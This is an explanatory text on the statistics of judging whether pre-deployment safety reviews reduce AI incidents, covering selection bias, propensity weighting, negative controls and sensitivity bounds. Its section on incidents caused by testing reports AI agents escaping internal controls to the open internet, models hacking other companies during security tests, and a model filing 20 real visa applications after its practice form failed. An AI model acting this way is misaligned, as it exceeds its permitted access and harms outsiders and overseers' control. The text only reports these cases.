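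The apparent fall in incidents per mile while monthly counts stayed flat is also hard to interpret. Over the 48 months with mileage data, the database held 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million miles in California, or about 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 each month, or about 1.1 over four years. That decline is large compared with the average but could be due to chance. The incidents come from several places and the miles only from California, so part of the trend could reflect driving elsewhere.

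### Why a list of failures cannot give a rate

Most AI incident databases have no entries for systems that ran all year without trouble, so they cannot show how many systems were at risk. In the worked example, a complete database would hold 32 incidents from reviewed systems and 40 from unreviewed ones. Those counts could give very different risk ratios, depending on how many of the 1,000 systems the developers reviewed.

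| Systems reviewed | Systems not reviewed | Risk if reviewed | Risk if not reviewed | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 32.0% | 4.4% | 7.2 |
| 400 (the worked example) | 600 | 8.0% | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| 800 | 200 | 4.0% | 20.0% | 0.2 |

The analyst can fill this gap without a record of every system by using a random sample of systems, including those without incidents, to estimate what share the developers reviewed. If the analyst sampled 100 of the 1,000 systems and found that developers had reviewed 40 of them, the estimated ratio would be (32/40) / (40/60) = 1.2, the same as from complete records. Medical researchers use this approach to study rare diseases. It does not remove the selection bias, and it requires a list of AI systems to sample from.

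Incidents per system may also be too crude a measure, because a chatbot with ten million users has far more opportunities to cause harm than one with a thousand. If developers mainly review their most popular products, reviewed systems could have more incidents per system than unreviewed ones but fewer per conversation. Usage figures would solve this problem where companies publish them.

Percentages calculated within a database can mislead for the same reason. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 54% of the records involving fully autonomous systems describe actual harm, compared with 8% for assistants that need a person's approval to act. This gap is not good evidence that autonomy makes agents more dangerous, because the two groups of records come from different mixes of sources. Attacks or failures in real use account for 33 of the records for autonomous systems, but only two for approval-based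 assistants. Most of the other records come from researchers demonstrating a weakness, which rarely harms anyone. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or how well safeguards work.

Abraham and colleagues suggest that incident reports record whether each system had an audit before deployment. Analysts could then separate incidents involving reviewed systems from those involving unreviewed ones, but they would still need the same information about systems without incidents.

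### Detection and compliance in 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* seems to offer strong evidence for monitoring AI systems after release. It examined 480 entries in the AI Incident Database from 2020 to 2026. Companies had detected 24 of the incidents through internal monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings had revealed the other 456.

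The authors then looked for evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They classed 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as fully or partly compliant, compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

Part of the gap comes from the method. The authors judged compliance with Article 72 from monitoring-related keywords in the incident reports and from how the incident was detected. If a company had found the incident through its own monitoring, they counted that as evidence that it monitored the system. They report no result that leaves out how the incident was detected, so readers can't tell how much of the gap would remain.

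They also found a gap under a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the rest. The gap may be smaller because this framework also covers what a company does after an incident, such as withdrawing the product. Monitoring evidence counts towards both frameworks, though the authors treat them as independent, so the two results may rest partly on the same evidence. The 45 incidents that were at least partly compliant with Article 72 make up 9.4% of the sample, exactly the share with evidence of continuous monitoring under the NIST framework.

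The authors caution that 24 incidents is a small sample and that companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways. They add that the database probably misses many incidents that companies find and resolve internally, so the 24 may come from unusually well-governed companies. They say that their automated coding is no substitute for a legal judgement, and that missing public evidence doesn't prove that a company failed to act. They warn against reading the figures as a causal effect, although they think internal monitoring "plausibly" contributes to compliance.

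The study also found that outsiders brought 95% of the incidents to light, which matters more for estimating the effect of reviews. If reviews help companies find and fix problems before outsiders notice, a smaller share of reviewed systems' incidents will appear in public databases, and reviews will look more effective at preventing incidents than they are.

### Incidents caused by testing

A safety review can cause an incident. The Hugging Face break-in began during a cybersecurity evaluation, when OpenAI agents got past internal controls and reached the open internet. Anthropic has reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

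The harm can also be more mundane. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

Whether to count incidents caused by testing depends on what the analyst wants to know. A regulator considering compulsory reviews should count them, because the harm would not have occurred without the tests. A hospital choosing between two released products mainly wants to know how they behave in use, so it can leave them out.

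In the worked example, reviewing all 1,000 systems would reduce incidents in use from 104 to 52. If 1% of reviews caused an incident during testing, there would be ten more, for a total of 62 and a risk ratio of 0.60 instead of 0.50. The reviews would cause as many incidents as they prevented only if 5.2% of them caused an incident during testing. These totals treat all incidents as equally serious, but a break-in at another company may do far more harm than a typical chatbot error.

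Public records could overstate the number of incidents caused by testing relative to incidents in use. Developers usually watch a model more closely during a test, and a company whose systems are broken into has a reason to report it publicly. An unreviewed model might do similar damage after release without anyone tracing the damage to it. Some tested models are also never released, so a rate per system in public use would leave out their incidents.

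Counting harmless test failures as incidents creates a different problem, because it would penalise developers for looking for faults. If a model tries to escape from a sealed test environment and the developer then fixes the fault, the review has worked as intended. Yet such findings make up much of the public record. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 285 of the 487 records come from research demonstrations or from security flaws that researchers reported, and only five of those 285 involved actual harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 75 came from a single security website, and none of the 75 involved actual harm. As in the AI Agent Index, a product can be listed simply because it was closely examined.

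General incident databases also contain reports of tests. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries about chatbots and self-harm for 2025, and three of them described safety tests.

Hoefer explains that US federal guidance from October 2026 defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromises its operator's controls. This definition is broad enough that it could include some failures during testing, because an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A developer that tests its agents more thoroughly could therefore record more incidents without causing any more harm. When estimating the effect of reviews, it is safest to separate harm in use, harm to outsiders during testing, and failures contained within a test, and to report the risk ratio with and without harm to outsiders during testing.

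### Who has to report incidents

As of December 2026, reporting duties cover only a small part of the AI market. Mengesha and colleagues described the EU and state rules as they stood in May, and Merken and Scarcella described the federal position in September.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | What they must report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | Harms outside the legal definition; no duty to tell the public |
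| California | A few large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Most AI companies and less severe harm; no duty to tell the public |
| New York (from 2027) | A few large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Most AI companies and less severe harm; no duty to tell the public |
| US federal law | No general duty for AI developers | Some events under other laws, such as cyber incidents that matter to investors | Dangerous behaviour found in testing that triggers no other law |

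In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine them. Matias and Zhang write that the gaps in New York's law include AI agents and open models. They also argue that the law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

US companies have some disclosure duties under laws that were not written for AI. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour has not caused a breach, harmed consumers or affected investors.

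In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and assigned an official to design a reporting process. NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices that month for handling incidents during training and testing, with channels for reporting near misses. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help someone suing the company. Wei and Heim found that other industries rarely use one system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reporting.

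The Hugging Face break-in shows how much reporting thresholds matter. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI notified the EU authorities. GovAI recommends extending the rules to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

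California's severity threshold and a definition of incidents that excludes near misses can both make reviews look more effective than they are. If a review turns a catastrophic failure into a moderate one, the incident no longer appears in the state's mandatory reports, although it still causes some harm.

Rules about who must report could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. California's reporting duties fall on large frontier developers, which also do much of the documented safety testing. Their incidents are therefore more likely to reach the authorities than those of small companies that don't review their systems and don't have to report. An analyst who compared the two groups using the state's files could conclude that reviewed systems fail more often. Comparing only developers with the same reporting duties would reduce this bias but leave few companies to compare.

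## Adjusting for recorded differences between systems

Analysts usually deal with selection by comparing reviewed systems with unreviewed ones that match on recorded characteristics, such as two coding agents in the same risk tier from similar companies. Statisticians call this *adjustment*. It can remove the bias caused by recorded differences, but often leaves bias caused by unrecorded ones. The calculations below assume the incident records are complete, so any error comes from selection alone.

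### The assumptions

$X$ denotes a system's recorded traits, such as its maker, product type and release date. An analyst needs three conditions to calculate the average effect from records.

- *Unconfoundedness*, $\{Y(1),Y(0)\}\perp R\mid X$. Among systems with the same recorded traits, review is unrelated to the potential outcomes. The developers might as well have drawn lots within each group.
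- *Overlap*, $0<P(R=1\mid X)<1$. Every kind of system has some chance of getting a review and some chance of going without.
- *Consistency*, $Y=Y(R)$. The recorded outcome of a reviewed system is its outcome with a review, and likewise for an unreviewed one. As Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, explain, this requires a well-defined treatment, without hidden variations, and no spillover from one unit to another.

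Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) give the standard account in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*. They point out that researchers running a randomised trial know unconfoundedness holds, because they control who gets the treatment. In other studies, researchers usually don't know whether it holds.

Unconfoundedness is the hardest of these conditions to believe for AI, because developers act on staff worries and early test results that outsiders never see. It cannot be tested with the recorded data, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed. For example, interpreting the adjusted recall odds for AI medical devices as the effect of clinical validation assumes that, among manufacturers with the same recorded traits, those that validated their devices were as careful as those that did not.

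If developers review all their frontier models, overlap fails for those models because there are no unreviewed ones to compare them with, and no formula can fix that. An analyst can leave frontier models out and estimate the effect among smaller systems, but the result may not apply to the models regulators worry about most. The analyst can also compare frontier models that had short reviews with those that had long ones, but this measures the effect of extra testing rather than the effect of having a review at all.

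A system recorded only as "reviewed" may have had anything from a checklist to weeks of red-teaming. Suppose half the reviews in a market were checklists that changed nothing, half were red-team exercises that halved the risk, and developers assigned them at random. The average risk ratio would be 0.75, which matches the effect of neither type. A law that accepted a checklist as a review would then prevent no incidents, despite the average reduction of 25%. Recording the hours spent and the testers' access and independence would let analysts separate the types of review, but each group would be smaller.

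Spillover occurs when a repair also reaches products that nobody reviewed. It is probably common, because many products share a base model. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents in their index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If reviews in the worked example were assigned at random, and shared repairs cut the risk of unreviewed systems by a quarter, from 10.4% to 7.8%, the risk ratio would be 5.2 / 7.8 = 0.67 instead of 0.50.

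An analyst could treat all products built on one base model as a single unit, but that would leave very few units. Reviews of a product are also hard to separate from reviews of its base model, since only four of the agents had system cards of their own. Spillover can also do harm when units compete for resources, an example Rosenbaum and Rubin give. Outside evaluators who spend a month on one model, for instance, can't spend that month on another.

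### Stratification

The simplest form of adjustment has three steps:

1. Divide the systems into groups, or *strata*, with the same recorded traits.
2. Within each stratum, calculate the risk among reviewed systems and the risk among unreviewed ones.
3. Average each risk across the strata, weighting every stratum by its share of all systems.

For the risk if developers reviewed every system, the calculation is

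$$\sum_x P(X=x)\;E[Y\mid R=1,\,X=x],$$

and for the risk with no reviews, $R=0$ replaces $R=1$.

If the developers in the worked example had recorded each system's true hazard level, the analyst would estimate an incident rate of 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2% if every system were reviewed and 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 4% = 10.4% if none were. The ratio of these rates is 0.50, the correct value. To estimate the effect on the reviewed systems alone, the analyst would instead use the mix of hazard levels among those systems. Without reviews, their incident rate would have been 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16.0%.

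Stratifying works well with one or two traits. Ten yes-or-no traits would make 1,024 strata, more than the number of systems in the example. Most strata would be empty or contain only reviewed systems or only unreviewed ones.

### Propensity scores and weighting

Rosenbaum and Rubin's solution was to replace the whole list of traits with a single number, the *propensity score*:

$$e(X)=P(R=1\mid X).$$

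The propensity score is the probability that a developer reviews a system, given the system's recorded traits. Analysts usually estimate it by logistic regression. Among systems with the same score, reviewed and unreviewed ones have the same distribution of recorded traits. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if unconfoundedness and overlap hold given all the traits, they also hold given the score alone. An analyst can therefore match or stratify on the score instead of on every trait.

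The score can also serve as a weight. In *inverse-probability weighting*, each reviewed system counts $1/e(X)$ times and each unreviewed one $1/(1-e(X))$ times, so a system whose treatment was unusual for its kind counts for more:

$$\text{estimated effect}=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{R_iY_i}{e(X_i)}-\frac1N\sum_i\frac{(1-R_i)Y_i}{1-e(X_i)}$$

In the worked example, the scores based on true hazard levels are 300/400 = 0.75 for high-hazard systems and 100/600 ≈ 0.17 for low-hazard systems.

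| | Systems | Incidents | Weight | Weighted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, high-hazard | 300 | 30 | 1.33 | 40 |
| Reviewed, low-hazard | 100 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Not reviewed, high-hazard | 100 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Not reviewed, low-hazard | 500 | 20 | 1.2 | 24 |

The weighted totals are 52 incidents with universal review and 104 with none, as they should be.

Weighting becomes unstable when overlap is thin. Suppose the developers had reviewed 396 of the 400 high-hazard systems. Each of the four unreviewed systems would have a weight of 100, so one extra incident among them would add 100 incidents to the estimate for a market without reviews. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to cap the scores. A cap of 0.95 would reduce each weight from 100 to 20. The estimate would vary less, but the four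 systems would represent only 80 high-hazard systems instead of 400, which introduces a new bias.

### Doubly robust estimation

Stratification relies on good estimates of risk, and weighting relies on good estimates of the chance of review. *Doubly robust* methods use both. The best-known one starts from a model that predicts each system's risk, then corrects the predictions with weighted errors. For the risk with review, the formula is

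$$\frac1N\sum_i\left[m_1(X_i)+\frac{R_i\,\{Y_i-m_1(X_i)\}}{e(X_i)}\right],$$

where $m_1(X_i)$ is the predicted risk of system $i$ with a review. The calculation for the risk without review uses the unreviewed systems and the weights $1/(1-e(X_i))$.

Suppose an analyst knows the hazard levels but uses a bad risk model that predicts 8.0% for every reviewed system. It predicts 24 incidents among the 300 high-hazard systems, which had 30, and 8 among the 100 low-hazard systems, which had 2. The errors (actual minus predicted incidents) are therefore +6 and −6. After weighting, they become +8 and −36, a total of −28 per 1,000 systems, or −2.8 percentage points. Adding this to the prediction gives the correct risk, 8.0 − 2.8 = 5.2%. The same procedure raises the risk without review from 6.7% to 10.4%.

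The estimate is also protected if the risk model is right but the propensity scores are wrong, because the prediction errors then average zero within each hazard level and the wrong weights add no bias. If both models are wrong, their errors multiply and the estimate can be poor. Zhang and colleagues compared four doubly robust methods in simulations and found that a regression weighting each unit by its inverse propensity score gave the best protection.

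When many traits are recorded, analysts increasingly use machine-learning models to estimate the risks and the scores. Bach and colleagues describe a version that fits these models on one part of the data and estimates the effect on another, then swaps the parts. They illustrate it with simulated data based on a question at the travel site Booking.com, whether customers who book an extra, such as a taxi, with their accommodation come back more often. Loyal customers may both book extras and come back, and if the data contain no good measure of loyalty, a better algorithm won't remove the bias. The same is true of every method above, including the "doubly robust" ones, because that term refers to mistakes in the models, not to missing traits.

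### Systems with different amounts of use

The worked example gives every system one year of exposure and at most one incident. Real products differ in use and can have many incidents, so analysts often fit a count regression, such as Poisson regression:

$$\log E[\text{incidents}_i]=\log(\text{exposure}_i)+\alpha+\beta R_i+\gamma X_i$$

The term $\log(\text{exposure}_i)$ is an *offset*. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so in the model, doubling a system's use doubles its expected incidents. The quantity $\exp(\beta)$ is the incident rate of reviewed systems divided by the rate of unreviewed systems with the same recorded traits.

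If a reviewed chatbot has 30 incidents in 10 million conversations and an unreviewed one has 5 in 1 million, the rates are 3 and 5 per million, a ratio of 0.6. One fault often causes a burst of incidents, so counts vary more than a plain Poisson model allows. Analysts need a model that allows for this extra variation, or their confidence intervals will be too narrow.

The offset can hide part of a review's benefit. If reviewers persuade a developer to restrict a product to fewer users, the number of incidents may fall while the rate per conversation stays the same.

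### A risk tier that is right 80% of the time

Analysts will rarely have the true hazard level, but they may have something related to it, such as a risk tier that the developer assigned before deciding on a review. Suppose the tier in the worked example matches the true hazard level for 80% of systems, whether or not the developers reviewed them. The strata would look like this (the decimals are expected numbers of incidents):

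| | Recorded as high-risk | Recorded as low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | 440 | 560 |
| Systems reviewed | 260 | 140 |
| Truly high-hazard among them | 240 (92%) | 60 (43%) |
| Incidents among reviewed systems | 24.4 (9.4%) | 7.6 (5.4%) |
| Systems not reviewed | 180 | 420 |
| Truly high-hazard among them | 80 (44%) | 20 (5%) |
| Incidents among unreviewed systems | 20 (11.1%) | 20 (4.8%) |
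| Risk ratio | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Averaging across the tiers gives a risk of 0.44 × 9.4% + 0.56 × 5.4% = 7.2% with review and 0.44 × 11.1% + 0.56 × 4.8% = 7.6% without, for a risk ratio of 0.95. Adjustment lowers the ratio from 1.20, but an analyst would still conclude that reviews do almost nothing, when they actually halve the risk. Weighting and doubly robust estimation also give 0.95, because they adjust for the same tiers. A count regression with one ratio for both tiers gives 0.93, because it weights the tiers differently.

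The bias remains because systems with the same recorded tier still differ in hazard. In the high tier, 92.3% of reviewed systems are truly high-hazard, compared with 44.4% of unreviewed ones. By the earlier formula for selection bias, this difference adds (92.3% − 44.4%) × (20 − 4) = 7.7 percentage points to the reviewed systems' risk. In the low tier it adds 6.1 points. The bias was 9.3 points without adjustment, so adjusting for the tier removes only a modest part of it.

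A more accurate tier would help, but the ratio approaches the truth slowly:

| Share of systems in the right tier | Adjusted risk ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 1.20 |
| 80% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

A larger sample would not correct this error, because it would have the same mix of true hazard levels in each tier. With 1,000 systems, the 95% confidence interval around 0.95 runs from roughly 0.59 to 1.53. With a million, it would run from about 0.93 to 0.96, and the analyst would be almost certain of a wrong answer. If the reviews had no effect at all, the same adjustment would give a ratio of 1.90, which in a large sample would look like firm evidence that reviews cause incidents.

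Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, studied false findings of this sort in psychology. With large samples and moderately reliable measures, the false positive rate approached 100% in some cases. They also found more errors with moderately reliable measures than with very poor ones. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced that pattern to the assumption that the treatment and the confounder are measured equally badly. In their model with an accurately measured treatment, a better measure of the confounder always leaves less bias. This suggests that a mediocre risk tier is still better than none when reviews are accurately recorded.

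Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, proved that adjusting for a trait with two levels gives a ratio between the unadjusted one and the truth if two conditions hold. First, errors in the recorded trait must be unrelated to treatment and outcome. Second, the true trait must change the risk in the same direction with and without treatment. The worked example meets both conditions, so its adjusted ratio of 0.95 falls between the unadjusted 1.20 and the true 0.50. When the second condition fails, adjustment can move the ratio further from the truth. In their counterexample, the true ratio is 1.246, the unadjusted ratio is 1.244 and the adjusted ratio is 1.203.

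Real risk tiers may not meet these conditions. Many have three or more levels, and Ogburn and VanderWeele cite earlier work showing that adjusting for such a trait can increase the bias or reverse its direction. A developer may also change a system's tier after a review, making the errors differ between reviewed and unreviewed systems. To improve the estimate, experts could reassess a random sample of both groups. The analyst could then estimate how often the tier is wrong in each group and correct the strata. Collecting more traits is less certain to work. Facebook has very detailed data on its users, yet adjusted estimates of advertising effects there often failed to match the results of randomised experiments.

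### What not to adjust for

Adjusting for some recorded variables creates bias. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses diagrams of which variables cause which to sort good controls from bad ones. Several of its "bad controls" have close equivalents in AI.

Fixes made after a review are part of its effect. If reviews work only by prompting fixes, comparing systems with the same fixes would make reviews appear to have no effect.

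The severity of the faults found in a review is known only for reviewed systems, so adjusting for it can mislead, even though it looks like an ideal measure of hazard. Suppose reviewers in the worked example find a serious fault in every high-hazard system and in no low-hazard one. An analyst who compares systems with "no serious fault on record" would then compare 100 reviewed systems, all low-hazard, with all 600 unreviewed ones, whatever their hazard. The risks are 2.0% and 6.7%, a ratio of 0.30, which makes the reviews look more effective than they are. An automatic scan of every system, run before anyone chose which to review, would avoid this problem.

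Whether a system appears in an incident database depends partly on whether it had an incident. A database that lists only systems with incidents cannot give an incident rate, and one that also lists systems with publicly reported weaknesses can give a misleading rate. Suppose developers had assigned reviews at random, and the database listed every system with an incident, 20% of the other reviewed systems, and 5% of the other unreviewed ones. The percentage is higher for reviewed systems because reviews tend to reveal weaknesses. Among listed systems, 22% of the reviewed ones and 70% of the unreviewed ones would have had an incident, a ratio of 0.31.

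Cinelli and colleagues describe a similar medical case. Smokers' babies had a higher risk of death than non-smokers' babies overall, but a lower risk among babies with a low birth weight. A likely reason is that a non-smoker's baby with a low birth weight must have some other problem, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than the effects of smoking. Analysts could be misled in the same way if they compared only products that launched late. A review is itself a reason for delay, while an unreviewed product may be late because something is seriously wrong with it. The comparison would then make reviews look more effective than they are.

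Adjusting only for traits recorded before the review avoids these errors, but it can still increase bias. Suppose an evaluator happened to have a free week, which made a review more likely but had no other connection with incidents. Adjusting for the free week removes a harmless source of variation in which systems were reviewed, so hidden hazard accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains. In linear models, this makes the existing bias larger. A variable like the free week is more useful as an instrument.

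### Negative controls

Analysts can look for leftover differences by repeating the analysis with a *negative control outcome*, which is an outcome that a review could not have changed. Suppose safety reviews do not affect whether a system goes offline. If reviewed systems have more outages than unreviewed ones in the same risk tier, the two groups probably differ in some way that the tier does not capture.

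In the worked example, suppose high-hazard systems are also more complicated, so 30% of them have an outage during the year, against 10% of low-hazard systems, and reviews don't change either figure. After adjustment for the 80% tier, the outage risk is 22.9% for reviewed systems and 14.4% for unreviewed ones. The ratio is 1.59, but it should be 1 because reviews have no effect on outages. The analyst would then have reason to suspect that the incident ratio of 0.95 may also be too high.

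Selection has inflated the incident ratio by a factor of 1.90 but the outage ratio by only 1.59, because hazard multiplies the risk of an incident by five and the risk of an outage by three. It would therefore be wrong to divide 0.95 by 1.59 and report a corrected incident ratio of 0.60. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that the bias may differ in size or direction between the two outcomes. Some methods do use negative controls to correct an estimate, but they need further assumptions.

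*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a valid control. The treatment must not affect the control, and the control must share the sources of bias of the outcome under study. For AI, these conditions are hard to meet together. A review might reveal a bug that crashes the system, or lead the developer to install a filter that crashes it, so ordinary outages may fail the first condition. Power cuts at a data centre are much less likely to depend on a review, but they have little to do with how dangerous the software is. Even in medicine, researchers rarely have definitive proof that a treatment has no effect on a control outcome (*A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence*, 2018).

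A check can fail for reasons other than hidden hazard. Developers who review a system may also monitor it more closely and log outages that others miss. The check would then fail because of differential detection, which recording more traits of the systems would not fix.

A passed check is only limited evidence that the incident ratio is unbiased. If outages depended only on server load, the outage ratio would be 1 however biased the incident ratio was. Two biases can also cancel, for instance if reviewed systems are more complicated but come from more careful companies. With few outages, the estimate may be too imprecise to reveal a difference. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result and which bias they are looking for. They cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share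 the biases of the main comparison.

Several controls can cover more sources of bias than one. *Evaluating the impact of instrumental variables in propensity score models* (2024) used 49 control outcomes to measure the bias left after adjustment in a comparison of two blood thinners. AI records contain far fewer than 49 suitable outcomes, but analysts could add a *negative control exposure*, something that developers do to their systems that should not affect incidents. For example, an accessibility audit, which checks whether disabled people can use a product, should not prevent leaks of customer data. If audited products still leak less often than similar unaudited ones, a likely explanation is that their developers are more careful, which could also make safety reviews look effective.

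## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for unrecorded reasons

Adjustment produces a single estimate by assuming that nothing unrecorded matters. If developers had unrecorded reasons for choosing which systems to review, an analyst can instead calculate *bounds*, the smallest and largest effects consistent with the records. The analyst can also run a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how strong an unrecorded reason would have to be to change the conclusion.

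### Bounds without assumptions

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how to bound an effect without assuming anything about how units came to be treated. His method replaces every missing potential outcome with its best possible value, then with its worst.

In the worked example, the 400 reviewed systems had 32 incidents. Nobody knows how many of the other 600 would have had an incident if they had been reviewed. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 600, so reviewing every system could have led to between 32 and 632 incidents. If no systems had been reviewed, the 600 unreviewed systems would still have had their 40 incidents, and the other 400 would have had between 0 and 400, for a total of 40 to 440.

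The average effect is lowest if universal review gives 32 incidents and no review gives 440, a difference of −408 per 1,000 systems, or −40.8 percentage points. It is highest with 632 and 40 incidents, or +59.2 points. In general,

$$-P(R{=}1,Y{=}0)-P(R{=}0,Y{=}1)\;\le\;\text{average effect}\;\le\;P(R{=}1,Y{=}1)+P(R{=}0,Y{=}0).$$

These four probabilities add up to 1, so the range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. Without assumptions, no comparison of reviewed and unreviewed systems can show whether reviews help, however many systems it covers. The records still halve the range of possible effects, which would otherwise run from −100 to +100 points.

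### Assumptions that narrow the range

If developers mainly review the systems that worry them, it may be reasonable to assume that the reviewed systems are at least as risky as the others. This must hold both if every system were reviewed and if none were. The 600 unreviewed systems would then have had a risk of at most 8.0% if reviewed, and the 400 reviewed systems a risk of at least 6.7% if not reviewed. The highest possible effect falls from +59.2 to +1.3 percentage points (8.0 − 6.7).

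The plain comparison also gave +1.3 points, but here that figure is an upper limit. Reviews might prevent many incidents, prevent none, or raise the average risk by at most 1.3 points.

The assumption does not change the lower limit of −40.8 points, which comes from an absurd case in which every reviewed system would have had an incident without its review. If experts agreed that at most 30% of the reviewed systems would have had one, there would be at most 40 + 120 = 160 incidents without any reviews, and the lower limit would rise to 3.2 − 16.0 = −12.8 points.

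| Assumptions, each added to those above | Lowest average effect | Highest average effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.8 | +59.2 |
| Reviewed systems are at least as risky as the others | −40.8 | +1.3 |
| At most 30% of reviewed systems would have had an incident without review | −12.8 | +1.3 |
| Reviews never cause incidents | −12.8 | 0 |

The true effect of −5.2 points lies within every range. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because reviews have caused incidents during testing, and a passed review could make a developer overconfident. It also assumes an answer to the question the analyst set out to study. A milder version would allow up to 1% of reviews to cause an incident. The upper limit would then be +1.0 points, only slightly lower than the +1.3 points without the assumption.

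A wrong assumption can produce a range that excludes the true effect. In the example where careful developers did most of the reviewing and reviews had no effect, reviewed systems were less risky than the others. An analyst who assumed they were at least as risky would get a range of −47.2 to −9.3 points and conclude that reviews help. The correct assumption, that reviewed systems are at most as risky as the others, gives −9.3 to +52.8 points, which includes the true effect of zero.

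### Unreported incidents

Missing reports widen these ranges. Suppose the database in the worked example may have missed up to half of the incidents in each group. The reviewed systems then had between 32 and 64 incidents, and the unreviewed ones between 40 and 80. The range without assumptions was already wide, so it grows only slightly and now runs from −44.8 to +62.4 points.

Incidents missing from the database weaken the bounds more once the analyst has narrowed the range. If the analyst assumes that reviewed systems are at least as risky as the others, missing incidents raise the upper limit from +1.3 to 16.0 − 6.7 = +9.3 points. The limit would rise only to +2.7 if the analyst knew that the database missed the same share of incidents in both groups. Learning whether detection rates differ between the groups is therefore more useful than learning the overall rate.

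### Cornfield's argument and the bounding factor

Sensitivity analysis began with a dispute about smoking. Studies in the 1950s found that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a hidden gene might cause both smoking and cancer. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes how Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by asking how strong such a gene's effect would have to be to explain the difference in risk.

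Suppose smoking has no effect, and people with the gene have $k$ times the cancer risk of people without it. If a share $h_1$ of smokers and a share $h_0$ of non-smokers have the gene, the observed risk ratio is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)h_1}{1+(k-1)h_0}.$$

However large $k$ is, this ratio cannot exceed $h_1/h_0$. To explain a nine-fold risk, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It would also have to raise the risk of cancer at least nine-fold.

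Both conditions are weaker than they could be. Write $q$ for $h_1/h_0$. For any given $q$ and $k$, the ratio is largest when every smoker has the gene ($h_1=1$), which gives

$$B=\frac{q\,k}{q+k-1}.$$

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, call this the *bounding factor*. They proved that the limit also holds for several hidden traits together, for traits with many levels, and for treatments that have an effect. The true risk ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by $B$. If the observed ratio is below 1, the true ratio is at most the observed ratio multiplied by $B$. In that case, $q$ measures how much more common the trait is among untreated units.

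In the worked example, high hazard is 75.0 / 16.7 = 4.5 times as common among reviewed systems as among unreviewed ones, and it multiplies the risk of an incident by 5. The bounding factor is therefore 4.5 × 5 / 8.5 = 2.65. Dividing the observed risk ratio of 1.2 by this factor gives a lower bound of 0.45 on the true ratio, which is 0.50. An analyst who suspected a trait this strong would know that reviews might cut the risk by more than half, despite the observed increase.

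Ding and VanderWeele explain that "without assumptions" applies only to statements about how strong a confounder would have to be. The claim that a confounder is no stronger than some value is an assumption.

### The E-value

The *E-value* reduces the two strengths to one number. It is the value that $q$ and $k$ would both need, if they were equal, to explain away an observed risk ratio $RR$:

$$\text{E-value}=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

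To calculate the E-value for a risk ratio below 1, the analyst first takes the ratio's inverse. In one early study of smoking, the risk ratio for lung cancer was 10.73, which gives an E-value of 20.95. The ratio of 1.2 in the worked example has an E-value of only 1.69, so a hidden trait modestly associated with both review and incidents could explain the apparent harm from reviews.

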